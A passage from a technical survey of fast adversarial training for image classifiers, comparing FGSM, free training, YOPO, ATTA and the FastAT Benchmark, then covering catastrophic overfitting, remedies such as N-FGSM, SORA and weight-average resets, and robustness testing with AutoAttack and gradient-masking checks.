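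$$u \sim \text{Uniform}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon), \qquad \delta = \text{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(u + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+u, y)\big)\Big)$$

It then updates the weights at $x + \delta$. This needs two passes, one at $x + u$ for the pixel gradient and one at $x + \delta$ for the weight gradient, so an epoch takes twice as long as an ordinary one. Free training computes both gradients in one pass because it takes them at the same input.

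"Fast is better than free" tested FGSM training on CIFAR-10 against a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts and a budget of 8/255. Plain FGSM training, which starts from the unaltered image, gave 0% robust accuracy. With a step size of 8/255, starting from the previous batch's perturbation gave 42.4%, and a random start gave 44.0%. Increasing the step size to 10/255 with a random start raised robust accuracy to 46.1%, with clean accuracy at 83.8%.

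A slightly larger step can help because it moves more pixels to the edge of the budget. With $\alpha = \varepsilon$, a pixel reaches the edge only if its random start already pointed in the harmful direction, which happens half the time. With $\alpha = 1.25\varepsilon$, about 62% of pixels reach it. With a step of 16/255, every pixel reaches it, but robust accuracy fell to 0%. This is an example of catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks during single-step training.

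The way the random start is drawn also matters. An earlier method by Tramèr and colleagues combined FGSM with a random start too, but it moved every pixel by plus or minus half the budget and then took a half-size step. Wong and colleagues ran both methods ten times on MNIST. Tramèr's method averaged 34.6% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 36 points, because some runs succeeded and others failed. Wong's method averaged 86.2% with a standard deviation of less than one point.

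They suggest that training fails when every pixel change in the training examples is $-\varepsilon$, 0 or $+\varepsilon$. Free training weakens this explanation. Its changes start at zero and move by $\varepsilon$ at a time, so they also take only these three values, yet the trained networks resist PGD.

Because FGSM is a weak attack, Wong and colleagues used an exact solver to check whether small MNIST networks trained with it were actually robust. For each image, the solver proves whether any change within the budget can fool the network. At a budget of 0.1, it proved that no such change could fool the FGSM-trained network on 96.8% of images, compared with 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. The solver was too slow for larger networks and for the training budget of 0.3.

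Most of the reported speed-up has little to do with the attack. Wong and colleagues also borrowed two techniques from a competition in fast ordinary training. A cyclic learning rate rises steadily from zero to a maximum and falls back again, which shortens training from hundreds of epochs to tens. Mixed-precision arithmetic does many of the calculations with 16-bit numbers, which recent GPUs process faster. They then measured how long each method needed to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network:

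| Method | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 15 | 25.4 | 6.3 |
| Free, $m = 8$ | 80 | 13.1 | 17.4 |
| PGD-7 | 10 | 104.9 | 17.5 |

Time per epoch is almost exactly proportional to the number of passes, which is one for free training, two for FGSM and eight for PGD-7. Free training loses its advantage over PGD because it needs eight times as many epochs. (Its 80 epochs count repeated passes over the same data, so it goes through the dataset only ten times.) With the original code, larger networks and about 200 epochs, PGD-7 took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware and free training took 674. A team that already runs PGD training can therefore save a lot of time by shortening its schedule, even before it changes the attack.

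The 45% threshold also favours the faster methods, because PGD training can exceed it by a wider margin. In longer runs with the same techniques, PGD-7 reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, against 46.1% in 12 minutes for FGSM and 46.2% in 21 minutes for free training. Wong and colleagues say FGSM training is as effective as PGD training, but in their own results it scored 4.6 points lower.

On ImageNet, FGSM with a random start took 12 hours on four consumer GPUs, compared with 52 hours for free training on the same machine. At a budget of 2/255, both reached about 43% robust accuracy, but free training's clean accuracy was 3.5 points higher. At 4/255, free training was ahead by 0.9 points on robust accuracy and 5.0 points on clean accuracy.

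Part of the time difference again comes from the schedule, which began with smaller images. Mixed precision alone would cut free training to 39 hours. When Wong and colleagues gave free training the full fast schedule and the same computing time as FGSM, it reached at most 27.8% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 30.2% for FGSM. They had not tuned the schedule for free training and caution against concluding that free training is incompatible with it.

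### YOPO and ATTA

YOPO ("you only propagate once") speeds up the multi-step attack. Wong and colleagues say it removes redundant calculations from the backpropagation that PGD repeats at every step. Mei and colleagues group it with free training because both compute the gradients for the attack and the weights in one forward and backward pass. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD is close to that of free training. With the same network and batch size, Shafahi and colleagues measured 48.03% for free training and cited 47.98% for YOPO.

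ATTA saves time by keeping adversarial changes from one epoch to the next. PGD training discards the change for each image after using it and starts from scratch in the next epoch. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) attacked saved copies of a network from the three preceding epochs and tried the resulting changes on the current network. The changes remained almost as damaging, and were more damaging than changes computed against separately trained networks.

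Their method therefore stores the altered version of every image and starts the next epoch's attack from it, so the single steps add up to a strong attack over several epochs. On CIFAR-10, one step per epoch over ten epochs raised the loss as much as a fresh 12-step attack. The budget still limits the total distance from the original image.

CIFAR-10 training randomly crops and flips each image, so a change stored in one epoch would not line up with the image in the next. ATTA reverses the crop and flip before storing the change. Without this step, robust accuracy was 42.6% instead of 51.0%. The weights also move quickly early in training, which makes old changes useless, so ATTA discards all stored changes every ten epochs.

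Zheng and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a wide network and one type of GPU:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 87.49% | 47.07% | 2,027 |
| Free, $m = 8$ | 85.54% | 47.68% | 640 |
| YOPO | 86.43% | 48.24% | 335 |
| ATTA, one step | 85.71% | 50.96% | 134 |
| ATTA, ten steps | 83.80% | 54.33% | 690 |

These figures probably overstate ATTA's advantage over PGD and free training. ATTA trained for 40 epochs on a schedule taken from YOPO, while PGD and free training used the settings recommended in their original papers. Training settings can shift robust accuracy by several points, so we can't tell how much of the difference in those two comparisons came from stored changes and how much from a better schedule. The comparison with YOPO is fairer, and there one-step ATTA was 2.7 points more robust. On ImageNet,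 Zheng and colleagues compared ATTA with the published result for free training. ATTA's robust accuracy was within 0.2 points of that result, and its clean accuracy was 3.7 points lower.

Storing information for every image also takes memory that grows with the dataset. FGSM-PGI, a later single-step method that starts its attack from gradients kept from earlier in training, needed 18.6 GB of GPU memory on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, compared with 4.6 GB for FGSM with a random start. *MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025) instead stores old examples to improve accuracy, using them in an extra loss term.

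### The FastAT Benchmark

Each of these comparisons changed the network, the schedule or the test along with the training method. In April 2026 Pan and Yao published the FastAT Benchmark to remove such differences. They reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase and trained each for 100 epochs without extra data, using the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and data augmentation. On CIFAR-10 every method used an 18-layer network. They set aside 1,000 training images, kept the weights that performed best on them against 10-step PGD, and repeated each run with three random seeds.

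The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results, with the standard deviation over the three runs after each AutoAttack figure. N-FGSM, LIET and NuAT are all single-step methods. N-FGSM draws its random start from a range wider than the budget. LIET removes label information during training to prevent catastrophic overfitting. NuAT penalises the network when its predictions vary among inputs close to an image.

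| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Time in seconds | Memory in GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 75.20% | 44.34% ± 0.17 | 1,979 | 1.40 |
| FGSM, random start | 77.66% | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 1,902 | 1.39 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 1,941 | 1.39 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 2,605 | 1.40 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 2,937 | 1.90 |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 6,954 | 1.30 |
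| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 | 1.39 |

Free training appears to match PGD in less than a third of the time, but whether the comparison is fair depends on which networks used weight averaging. Pan and Yao state that every method used it, yet they list separate entries for PGD with and without it.

Judging by memory use, plain PGD is probably the only entry without averaging. It uses less memory than any other method on all three datasets. PGD with averaging uses 0.08 or 0.09 GB more each time, even on Tiny-ImageNet, where total memory use more than triples. Averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, which would add a nearly constant amount because its size depends on the network and hardly at all on the images.

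If so, free training should be compared with PGD plus averaging, which is 6 points better under AutoAttack and 7 points better on clean images. Even compared with plain PGD, free training is equally robust but 10 points less accurate on clean images. Pan and Yao don't give the number of replays $m$ they used, and a different number might improve free training's result.

Some methods fall further behind on harder datasets. NuAT nearly matches PGD with averaging on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 its accuracy under AutoAttack was 14.4%, compared with 26.9% for PGD with averaging, and its clean accuracy varied by 14 points between runs. On Tiny-ImageNet it scored 10.2%, compared with 19.8%. LIET stayed within 0.5 points of PGD with averaging on all three datasets. Pan and Yao helped develop LIET, so confirmation by another group would be useful.

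### Choosing a method

When computing time allows, PGD training with weight averaging is the safest choice for a network that will be deployed. In the benchmark, it had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and its results varied little between runs. A short cyclic schedule is worth trying first because it may reduce training time enough to make PGD practical without changing the attack.

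If about 40% of that time is available, LIET is the best-supported option. If less than 30% is available, N-FGSM is preferable to free training, because the two took about equally long in the benchmark and N-FGSM was more accurate on clean and attacked images on all three datasets. Under AutoAttack on Tiny-ImageNet, it was more accurate by more than 5 points. Single-step methods also suit early experiments, where a team wants to compare many settings before one long PGD run.

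There is less evidence for larger networks, because the benchmark covers only 18-layer networks and small images. On full-size ImageNet, free training kept more clean accuracy than FGSM with a random start, so it may still be worth using there if training can take several times as long. Methods that store a change or gradient for every image are impractical on large datasets unless there is memory to spare.

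The risk of a failed run matters most for single-step training, where identical settings can give very different networks. FGSM with a random start had a standard deviation of 5.33 points, and one benchmark method, ELLE, had a standard deviation of 25 points. Keeping the weights that score best on held-out images hides part of this risk. Plain FGSM ended at 0% in the tests by Wong and colleagues but scored 37.3% in the benchmark, probably because Pan and Yao kept weights from before the collapse. Anyone who uses a single-step method needs to do the same, testing the network with a multi-step attack on held-out images throughout training. If a run takes days and there is time for only one, PGD is worth the extra passes.

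## Detecting and preventing catastrophic overfitting

A network trained with a single-step attack can lose nearly all its robustness within a few dozen weight updates, with little sign of it in the training log. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 using plain FGSM with a budget of 8/255. Within one epoch, its accuracy under 10-step PGD on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5%, while it remained robust to the FGSM attack used in training. Pan repeated the run, saving the weights every 25 batches, and found that the fall took about 75 batches.

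Clean accuracy does not reveal catastrophic overfitting either. Between two checkpoints that Pan saved 100 batches apart, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% while accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%. In step-size experiments by Wong and colleagues, the network that collapsed with a step of 16/255 had higher clean accuracy (86.1%) than the robust one trained with 10/255 (83.8%). Training collapsed at every step size they tried above 11/255. Some learning-rate schedules and training lengths also make a collapse more likely, so a step size that is safe in one setup may fail in another.

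Of the held-out images that initially resisted PGD-10, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median image. Images that the network had classified by a narrow margin tended to fail first, and the order was similar in a second, separately trained network.

### Competing explanations

GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in 2020, is based on the idea that catastrophic overfitting occurs when the loss stops being locally linear. FGSM finds the worst change only if the gradient points in roughly the same direction throughout the perturbation budget. If the loss surface bends, a full-size step can skip the most damaging changes, and the network never trains on them. Pan's measurements fit this explanation, since the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) fell from 0.82 to 0.00 during the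 100 batches of the collapse. The bending explains why FGSM stops working as an attack, but not why the surface bends so suddenly.

*SORA* traces the bend to the fixed step size and calls the problem epsilon overfitting. If every training image lies at about the same distance from its original, the network can learn to classify images correctly at that distance while misclassifying images closer to the original. One collapsed network resisted FGSM steps of 6/255 but often failed at 2/255. Wong and colleagues had also found that PGD changes against a collapsed network tended to lie inside the budget, while those against a robust network lay near its edge. A step of 16/255 is the extreme case of training at a fixed distance, because it moves every pixel to the edge of the budget.

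Results from a later method, N-FGSM (de Jorge and colleagues, 2022), suggest that variety in the size of the changes matters more than a small average. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had proposed that random starts help by making the average change smaller. With the 10/255 step, random-start FGSM changes a pixel by about 6.9/255 on average, compared with 8/255 for plain FGSM. N-FGSM draws its random start from twice the budget and does not clip the result back, so its average change is about 10/255, yet it trains reliably on CIFAR-10.

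Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which the attacker plants a pattern, called a trigger, in the training images so that the network gives a chosen label whenever the pattern appears. FGSM uses the correct label to compute each change to an image, so the change can carry information about that label. The network may then learn to identify the label from the change instead of from the picture.

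To test this, they penalised each change that resembled the running average of changes for its class. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, random-start FGSM training ended with 0% accuracy under PGD-10 without the penalty and 34.0% with it.

That result is weaker evidence for a trigger than it looks, because the penalty constrains the network's gradients, which might prevent a collapse whether or not a trigger exists. (As written, the penalty also compares gradient signs, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the code presumably uses something smoother.) If the changes carried labels, changes for different classes should be easy to tell apart, but Zhao and colleagues found that they were distinct in the stable network and overlapped completely after the collapse. They concede that triggers contribute only marginally for one of the two training methods they studied.

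Pan studied the weights instead of the attack. Around the time of the collapse, he paired the current weights with their moving average 12 times and tested networks along the straight line between each pair. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every line, so it supplies almost no gradient to push the weights back. After the collapse, however, moving from the average to the current weights removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Pan concludes that random noise from the batches makes the weights drift away.

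The flat loss explains why a collapsed network doesn't recover, but it doesn't prove that the drift is random. A small, steady gradient could also move the weights a long way, and Pan himself reports that the drift in plain FGSM training has a consistent direction. The runs by Zhao and colleagues at 16/255 also suggest that collapse eventually lowers the training loss, since accuracy under FGSM rose from 34.3% at the most robust point of training to 76.6% at the end.

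Pan's data are also evidence against a separate trigger pathway in a small part of the network. He restored the groups of weights that had changed most, a fifth of the total, to their values before the collapse, but accuracy under PGD-10 rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% in the healthy network. On present evidence, a fixed step on a curved loss surface is the best explanation of how a collapse starts.

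### Warning signs

FGSM with a random start already computes the pixel gradient at $x+u$ to choose the attack step $\delta$. Extending the backward pass of the weight update down to the pixels gives a second pixel gradient, at $x+u+\delta$, for almost no extra cost. PertAlign, the warning measure in *SORA*, is the cosine between the two:

$$\text{PertAlign} = \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+u, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+u+\delta, y)\big)$$

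Suppose an image has two pixels and the gradient at the start is $(3, 4)$. If the gradient after the step is $(4, 3)$, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients is $24/25 = 0.96$, and the loss surface is nearly linear. If it is $(4, -3)$, the cosine is 0, and the starting gradient is of little use for choosing the next direction.

For a small step of size $\alpha$ in direction $v$, with starting gradient $g$ and matrix of second derivatives $H$,

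$$1 - \text{PertAlign} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\frac{\lVert (Hv)_{\perp g} \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2}$$

where $(Hv)_{\perp g}$ is the part of $Hv$ perpendicular to $g$. The gap grows with the square of the step size, so values from runs with different steps are not directly comparable.

In the FGSM run that *SORA* examines, PertAlign began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. Pan's cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions gave an earlier warning, falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, but it requires running PGD. Both warning periods are shorter than an epoch, so logging only once per epoch can miss them.

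The other warning sign is accuracy under PGD on held-out images. If $p_t$ is this accuracy after epoch $t$, the quantity to watch is the drop from the best value so far:

$$d_t = \max_{s \le t} p_s - p_t$$

Over 600 epochs of healthy training with his own method, Pan never saw a drop of more than 6.5 points, while every collapse began with a drop of at least 9.6 points. Other methods may need a different threshold.

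The attack used for this check must have enough steps. In Pan's runs, accuracy under PGD-3 with steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while PGD-10 was defeating the network. After a collapse, the loss is so flat around many images that a short attack stalls before it reaches a damaging change. This is a case of gradient masking. Wong and colleagues detected collapses with PGD-5 on a single training batch, but ten steps is a safer minimum given Pan's result. Even PGD-10 can understate the damage. One collapsed network tested by Zhao and colleagues had 11.4% accuracy under PGD-10, but 3.7% under PGD-50 and 0.1% under AutoAttack.

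The two warning signs work better together. One of Pan's collapsed networks scored 43.2% under PGD-10 on held-out images and only 7.5% under AutoAttack, but its low cosine of 0.055 revealed the collapse. Another passed both checks, with 59.2% under PGD-10 and a cosine of 0.854, but scored 25.6% under PGD-50 on the test set. Pan attributes this to memorisation of the validation distribution, which is puzzling because the validation images were kept out of training. The only obvious clue was the network's clean accuracy of 92.6%, about 12 points above that of his healthy networks. A run that looks healthy throughout therefore still needs a final test with a strong attack on separate images.

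### Noise and penalties

The simplest remedy is to stop training when PGD accuracy drops and keep the earlier weights. Wong and colleagues reached 38.9% robust accuracy this way with plain FGSM training, and 40.4% with a step of 16/255. Both networks had only about 71% clean accuracy because training had stopped early.

N-FGSM tries to prevent the collapse with more noise:

1. Draw a random change $u$ with every pixel between $-2\varepsilon$ and $+2\varepsilon$.
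2. Compute the pixel gradient at $x+u$.
3. Add $\varepsilon$ times its sign to $u$.
4. Clip the image to valid pixel values, but not to the budget, and update the weights.

With a budget of 8/255, a training image can differ from its original by up to 24/255 per pixel. The method needs two passes per update, the same as FGSM with a random start.

GradAlign adds a penalty to the loss on the FGSM images:

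$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda\Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\eta$ is random noise within the budget, and a common weight is $\lambda = 0.2$. Training therefore favours networks whose gradient points the same way at the clean image and at a random neighbour. The penalty contains gradients, so each weight update must differentiate through them, which takes much more computation than PertAlign. *SORA* also argues that the penalty straightens the loss in harmless directions as well as adversarial ones, which lowers clean accuracy.

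GradAlign's extra computation brings little benefit at the usual perturbation budget. In the FastAT Benchmark, it reached 48.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, against 47.8% for N-FGSM. It also does not always prevent catastrophic overfitting. At a budget of 16/255, all three GradAlign runs by Zhao and colleagues collapsed to 0% accuracy under PGD-10, though a larger $\lambda$ might have prevented this.

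One of two remedies Zhao and colleagues propose is to train a collapsed network on clean images for an epoch and then resume adversarial training. All three random-start FGSM runs stayed stable when they retrained all layers, ending at about 34% accuracy under PGD-10, but all three collapsed again when they retrained only the early layers. They warn that relapses are common.

Their other remedy penalises outlying weights. For each convolutional layer with average absolute weight $\bar{w}$, it adds

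$$\sum_{w} \exp\left(\frac{|w - \bar{w}|}{\bar{w}} - 10\right)|w - \bar{w}|$$

to the loss, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The exponential makes the penalty negligible until a weight lies roughly ten times the layer average away from that average. With a budget of 16/255, it kept random-start FGSM stable in three runs and gave 15.7% under AutoAttack. NuAT was equally stable and scored higher, at 18.1%. The penalty did better on top of FGSM-MEP, which starts each attack from changes accumulated in earlier epochs, reaching 22.2% under AutoAttack at the end of training.

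### SORA's adaptive step

SORA shortens the attack step when the loss surface bends:

1. Draw a random start $u$ within the budget and compute the pixel gradient $g$ at $x+u$. Let $p$ be its sign.
2. For each pixel value, draw a step size at random between 0 and the current limit $\alpha^*$, and move by that amount along $p$. Clip only to valid pixel values.
3. Update the weights at the altered image and keep the pixel gradient $g'$ from the same backward pass.
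4. Compute the ratio $p \cdot g' / \lVert g \rVert_1$ and mix it into a running average $v$ with a weight of 5%.
5. Set the step limit for the next batch:

$$\alpha^* = \min\left(2\varepsilon,\; \frac{0.02}{1-v}\right), \quad \text{or } 2\varepsilon \text{ if } v \ge 1$$

The ratio in line 4 is the slope of the loss along $p$ after the step divided by the slope before it. A value near 1 means the loss is still rising as fast as at the start. A low value means the step ended near a peak, and a negative value means it went past one. The formula for $\alpha^*$ comes from treating the loss along $p$ as a parabola and finding its highest point. With $v = 0.9$, the limit stays at its maximum of 16/255. With $v = 0.5$ it shrinks to about 10/255, and with $v = 0$ to about 5/255.

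The method takes two passes per update because it applies each measurement to the next batch instead of running another attack. This assumes that the weights change little between batches and that a collapse affects all images in the same way.

*SORA* compares the method with other single-step methods on two harder datasets, PathMNIST (small microscope images of tissue) and ImageNet-100 (a 100-class subset of ImageNet). The comparison uses an 18-layer network and a budget of 8/255. AAER penalises training examples whose loss falls during the attack.

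| Method | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

On PathMNIST, SORA is the only one of the four that remains robust. On ImageNet-100, it beats AAER by only 1.4 points under AutoAttack, but by 9 points in clean accuracy.

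On PathMNIST, matching the step to the bend mattered far more than varying it randomly, which also complicates the fixed-step explanation. Removing the random step sizes in line 2 lowered accuracy under PGD-10 only from 45.6% to 45.4%, while removing the adaptive limit lowered it to 17.2%.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the limit stayed at 16/255 for almost the whole run, the same step size that gave Wong and colleagues 0%. The adaptive part was hardly active, so random step sizes and the absence of clipping probably prevented the collapse.

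### Resetting weights to their moving average

Pan's remedy undoes a collapse soon after it starts. In his FGSM runs, the moving average of the weights still scored 44% to 46% under PGD-10 while the current weights collapsed. His procedure uses that average as a backup:

1. Train as usual and update the moving average after every batch, with $\tau = 0.9995$.
2. After each epoch, measure the current weights under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images and compute the drop $d_t$.
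3. If $d_t$ exceeds 8 points, replace the current weights with the average. Skip this if fewer than three epochs have passed since the last reset, or after five resets.
4. At the end, keep the weights with the best held-out accuracy under PGD-10.

The reset takes almost no time, but it depends on a training loss that requires more computation. Pan trains on clean images and penalises differences between the network's outputs for each clean image and its altered version. One penalty applies to each image separately, and another, taken from NuAT, applies to the whole batch. A CIFAR-10 run takes 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest two-pass methods and about 2 hours for PGD training.

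On CIFAR-10, four runs with resets enabled averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack, almost the same as the benchmark's 50.49% for PGD with weight averaging. None of these runs collapsed, while two of four runs without resets collapsed to about 7.5%. However, a reset occurred in only one of the four runs that allowed it. Another run that had collapsed without the procedure finished normally without needing a reset, so part of the improvement was luck. Pan calculates that four successes are consistent with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

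The best evidence for the reset comes from repeating a single run with two different thresholds. The two versions were identical up to epoch 18. With a threshold of 8 points, the reset came at the first abnormal epoch, and the network's final accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.6%. With a threshold of 10 points, the reset came one epoch later, and the final accuracy was 7.9%. Resetting at epoch 18 regardless of the measurements gave 50.0%, so the recovery was due to the reset itself.

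Pan argues that the average stays robust because random drift cancels out in it. A simpler explanation is that the average changes slowly. New weights make up less than 4% of it after 75 updates and about 17% after a full epoch with batches of 128, which may be why a one-epoch delay was so harmful. If this is right, reloading the last good checkpoint could work just as well, but Pan's list of control experiments doesn't include that comparison.

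The reset fails on plain FGSM training, where the moving average of the weights eventually collapses too. Pan got 38.3% under AutoAttack in that setting, but the benchmark had already reached 37.3% without resets, which Pan attributes to its use of the moving average. When the number of resets was not limited, 68 occurred in 100 epochs. The method also scored 27.15% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet, slightly ahead of both LIET and PGD with averaging. No reset took place in those runs, so the results are due to the training loss, whose penalty weights Pan tuned for each dataset.

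### Choosing a remedy

SORA and the reset have not been compared directly, since Pan's table omits SORA and the SORA experiments predate his method. The results for each method come from its own developers. Pan took his baseline figures from the benchmark he helped create and tested only 18-layer networks on images of at most 64 by 64 pixels. The SORA experiments cover six datasets and four network families, but the competing methods ran at their published settings. A search for better settings on PathMNIST found none that worked there without markedly worse results on other datasets.

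For small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, N-FGSM is a reasonable first choice because it is simple and needs no more passes than random-start FGSM. SORA is the better candidate for medical images or other data with fine texture, where N-FGSM may fail completely. Pan's method makes sense only with his training loss, and it saves less computation than the others because it still needs half as much as PGD.

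## Testing a trained network and weighing what robustness costs

Because a stronger attack may find damaging changes that a weaker one missed, a test should search harder than the training attack did and use several kinds of attack. For an image classifier, the following order works:

1. Fix the threat model and the budget, put the network in evaluation mode, and use test images that played no part in choosing weights or settings.
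2. Measure clean accuracy, both for this network and for an ordinarily trained one of the same design.
3. Run PGD with at least 50 steps and ten random restarts. Count an image as correct only if the network gets it right after every restart.
4. Run AutoAttack, the standard set of strong attacks.
5. Run a long attack that doesn't use gradients, and try changes computed on other networks.
6. If the network contains an unusual component, such as rounding, random noise or a filter, write an attack that takes it into account.
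7. Repeat PGD with larger budgets until accuracy reaches zero.

Restarts matter for images on which PGD succeeds only occasionally. If one run has a 5% chance of success, ten independent runs have a $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, chance of succeeding at least once.

Measuring robustness precisely also requires enough test images. The example code for RobustBench, a public leaderboard and software library for robust image classifiers, uses a batch of 50 images. The example network's accuracy is 58% under PGD and 54% under a stronger attack, a difference of two images. The margin of error is about 14 points either way with 50 images, compared with about one point with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

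### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if the network still classifies it correctly under all of them. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, so a badly chosen setting can't weaken them. One of these two tries to increase the cross-entropy loss. It can fail when a network is very confident, because the gradient becomes too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent and is rounded to zero. For example, multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 changes no label, but it turns a lead of 1.2 for the correct label into a lead of 120, which is large enough to cause this failure.

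The other version of PGD avoids this problem with a different loss. With scores $z_i$, correct label $y$, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ as the largest and third-largest scores, its basic form is

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Multiplying all scores by the same number does not change this ratio. The remaining attacks are FAB, which searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and Square, which tries random square-shaped changes and uses only the network's outputs.

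Accuracy is normally somewhat lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. In the FastAT Benchmark, Pan and Yao measured 54.2% under 50-step PGD and 50.5% under AutoAttack for PGD training with weight averaging. A much wider gap may mean that PGD overestimates robustness. ELLE, a single-step method that encourages a locally linear loss, averaged 47.2% under 50-step PGD but only 32.5% under AutoAttack.

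### Gradient masking

Early defences often made the gradients useless to an attacker without making the network more robust. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, credit Athalye and colleagues (2018) with showing that such defences give a false sense of security. Several test results point to gradient masking:

- A one-step attack does more damage than a multi-step attack with the same budget.
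- An attack without gradients, or with changes computed on another network, does more damage than PGD on the network itself.
- Random changes fool the network on images where PGD fails.
- Accuracy stays above zero at budgets large enough to turn every image the same grey.

*Auto-ART* (2026) presents a testing tool that looks for gradient masking before the main attacks. One of its checks measures how close PGD came to a local maximum of the loss. For a change $\delta$ with pixel gradient $g$, the usual measure is

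$$\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_1 - \delta \cdot g$$

This measure is zero when every pixel has moved to the edge of the budget in the direction of its gradient. For the three-input linear classifier from earlier, it is 0.08 at the unaltered input and zero after the FGSM step. *Auto-ART* uses thresholds of 0.1 for this measure and 0.15 for the gap between attacks with and without access to the network's gradients. The measure is also zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it can miss a network whose loss is flat around an image. The comparison with a gradient-free attack covers that case.

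AutoAttack exposes many masked networks. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists three published defences that have clean accuracies between 89% and 94% but score between 0% and 0.3% under AutoAttack, about the same as an undefended network. But AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. One network keeps only the largest values in each layer, which makes its gradients jump. It scored 18.5% under AutoAttack but only 7.4% after 30 restarts of the Square attack. Another network adds a block based on differential equations to an existing robust network. Its accuracy under attack fell from 71.3% to 64.2% when the testers added perturbations computed on the original network.

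*MeanSparse* (2024) shows why unusual components need their own attack. The method takes a finished robust network and removes small variations of its internal values around their mean. Where a value no longer varies, its gradient is zero, so PGD gets no information from it. The remedy, which Athalye and colleagues introduced, keeps the component when computing the output but replaces its derivative with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. RobustBench reports the results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100:

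| Dataset and original network | Original, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The first number in each name is the number of layers, and the second is the width relative to a basic design. In all three cases, the apparent gain disappears, and the modified network is slightly less robust than the original.

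### Robust overfitting

Most image networks can train for a long time without losing much test accuracy, but adversarially trained networks often lose robust accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter described this problem in 2020 in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. Robust test accuracy typically peaks soon after the first drop in the learning rate, then declines for the rest of training while robust training accuracy keeps rising. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, the decline is gradual and also affects multi-step training. Clean test accuracy may keep improving during the decline, so monitoring it alone can miss the problem.

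In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Lin (2025) traces ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting all to networks memorising particular training patterns too strongly. If that is right, more varied training data should reduce robust overfitting, and experiments with generated images support this.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights that score best under PGD on held-out images. On RobustBench, the early-stopped network from Rice and colleagues scores 53.4% under AutoAttack, compared with 44.0% for the Mądry group's. The Rice network is also twice as wide, so early stopping doesn't explain the whole difference. Weight averaging helps too, but it doesn't replace early stopping.

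More data helps most, and the extra images can be artificial. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and can then generate new ones from pure noise. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches, on CIFAR-10 with 50 million generated images available. They varied the share of generated images in training:

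| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (40-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

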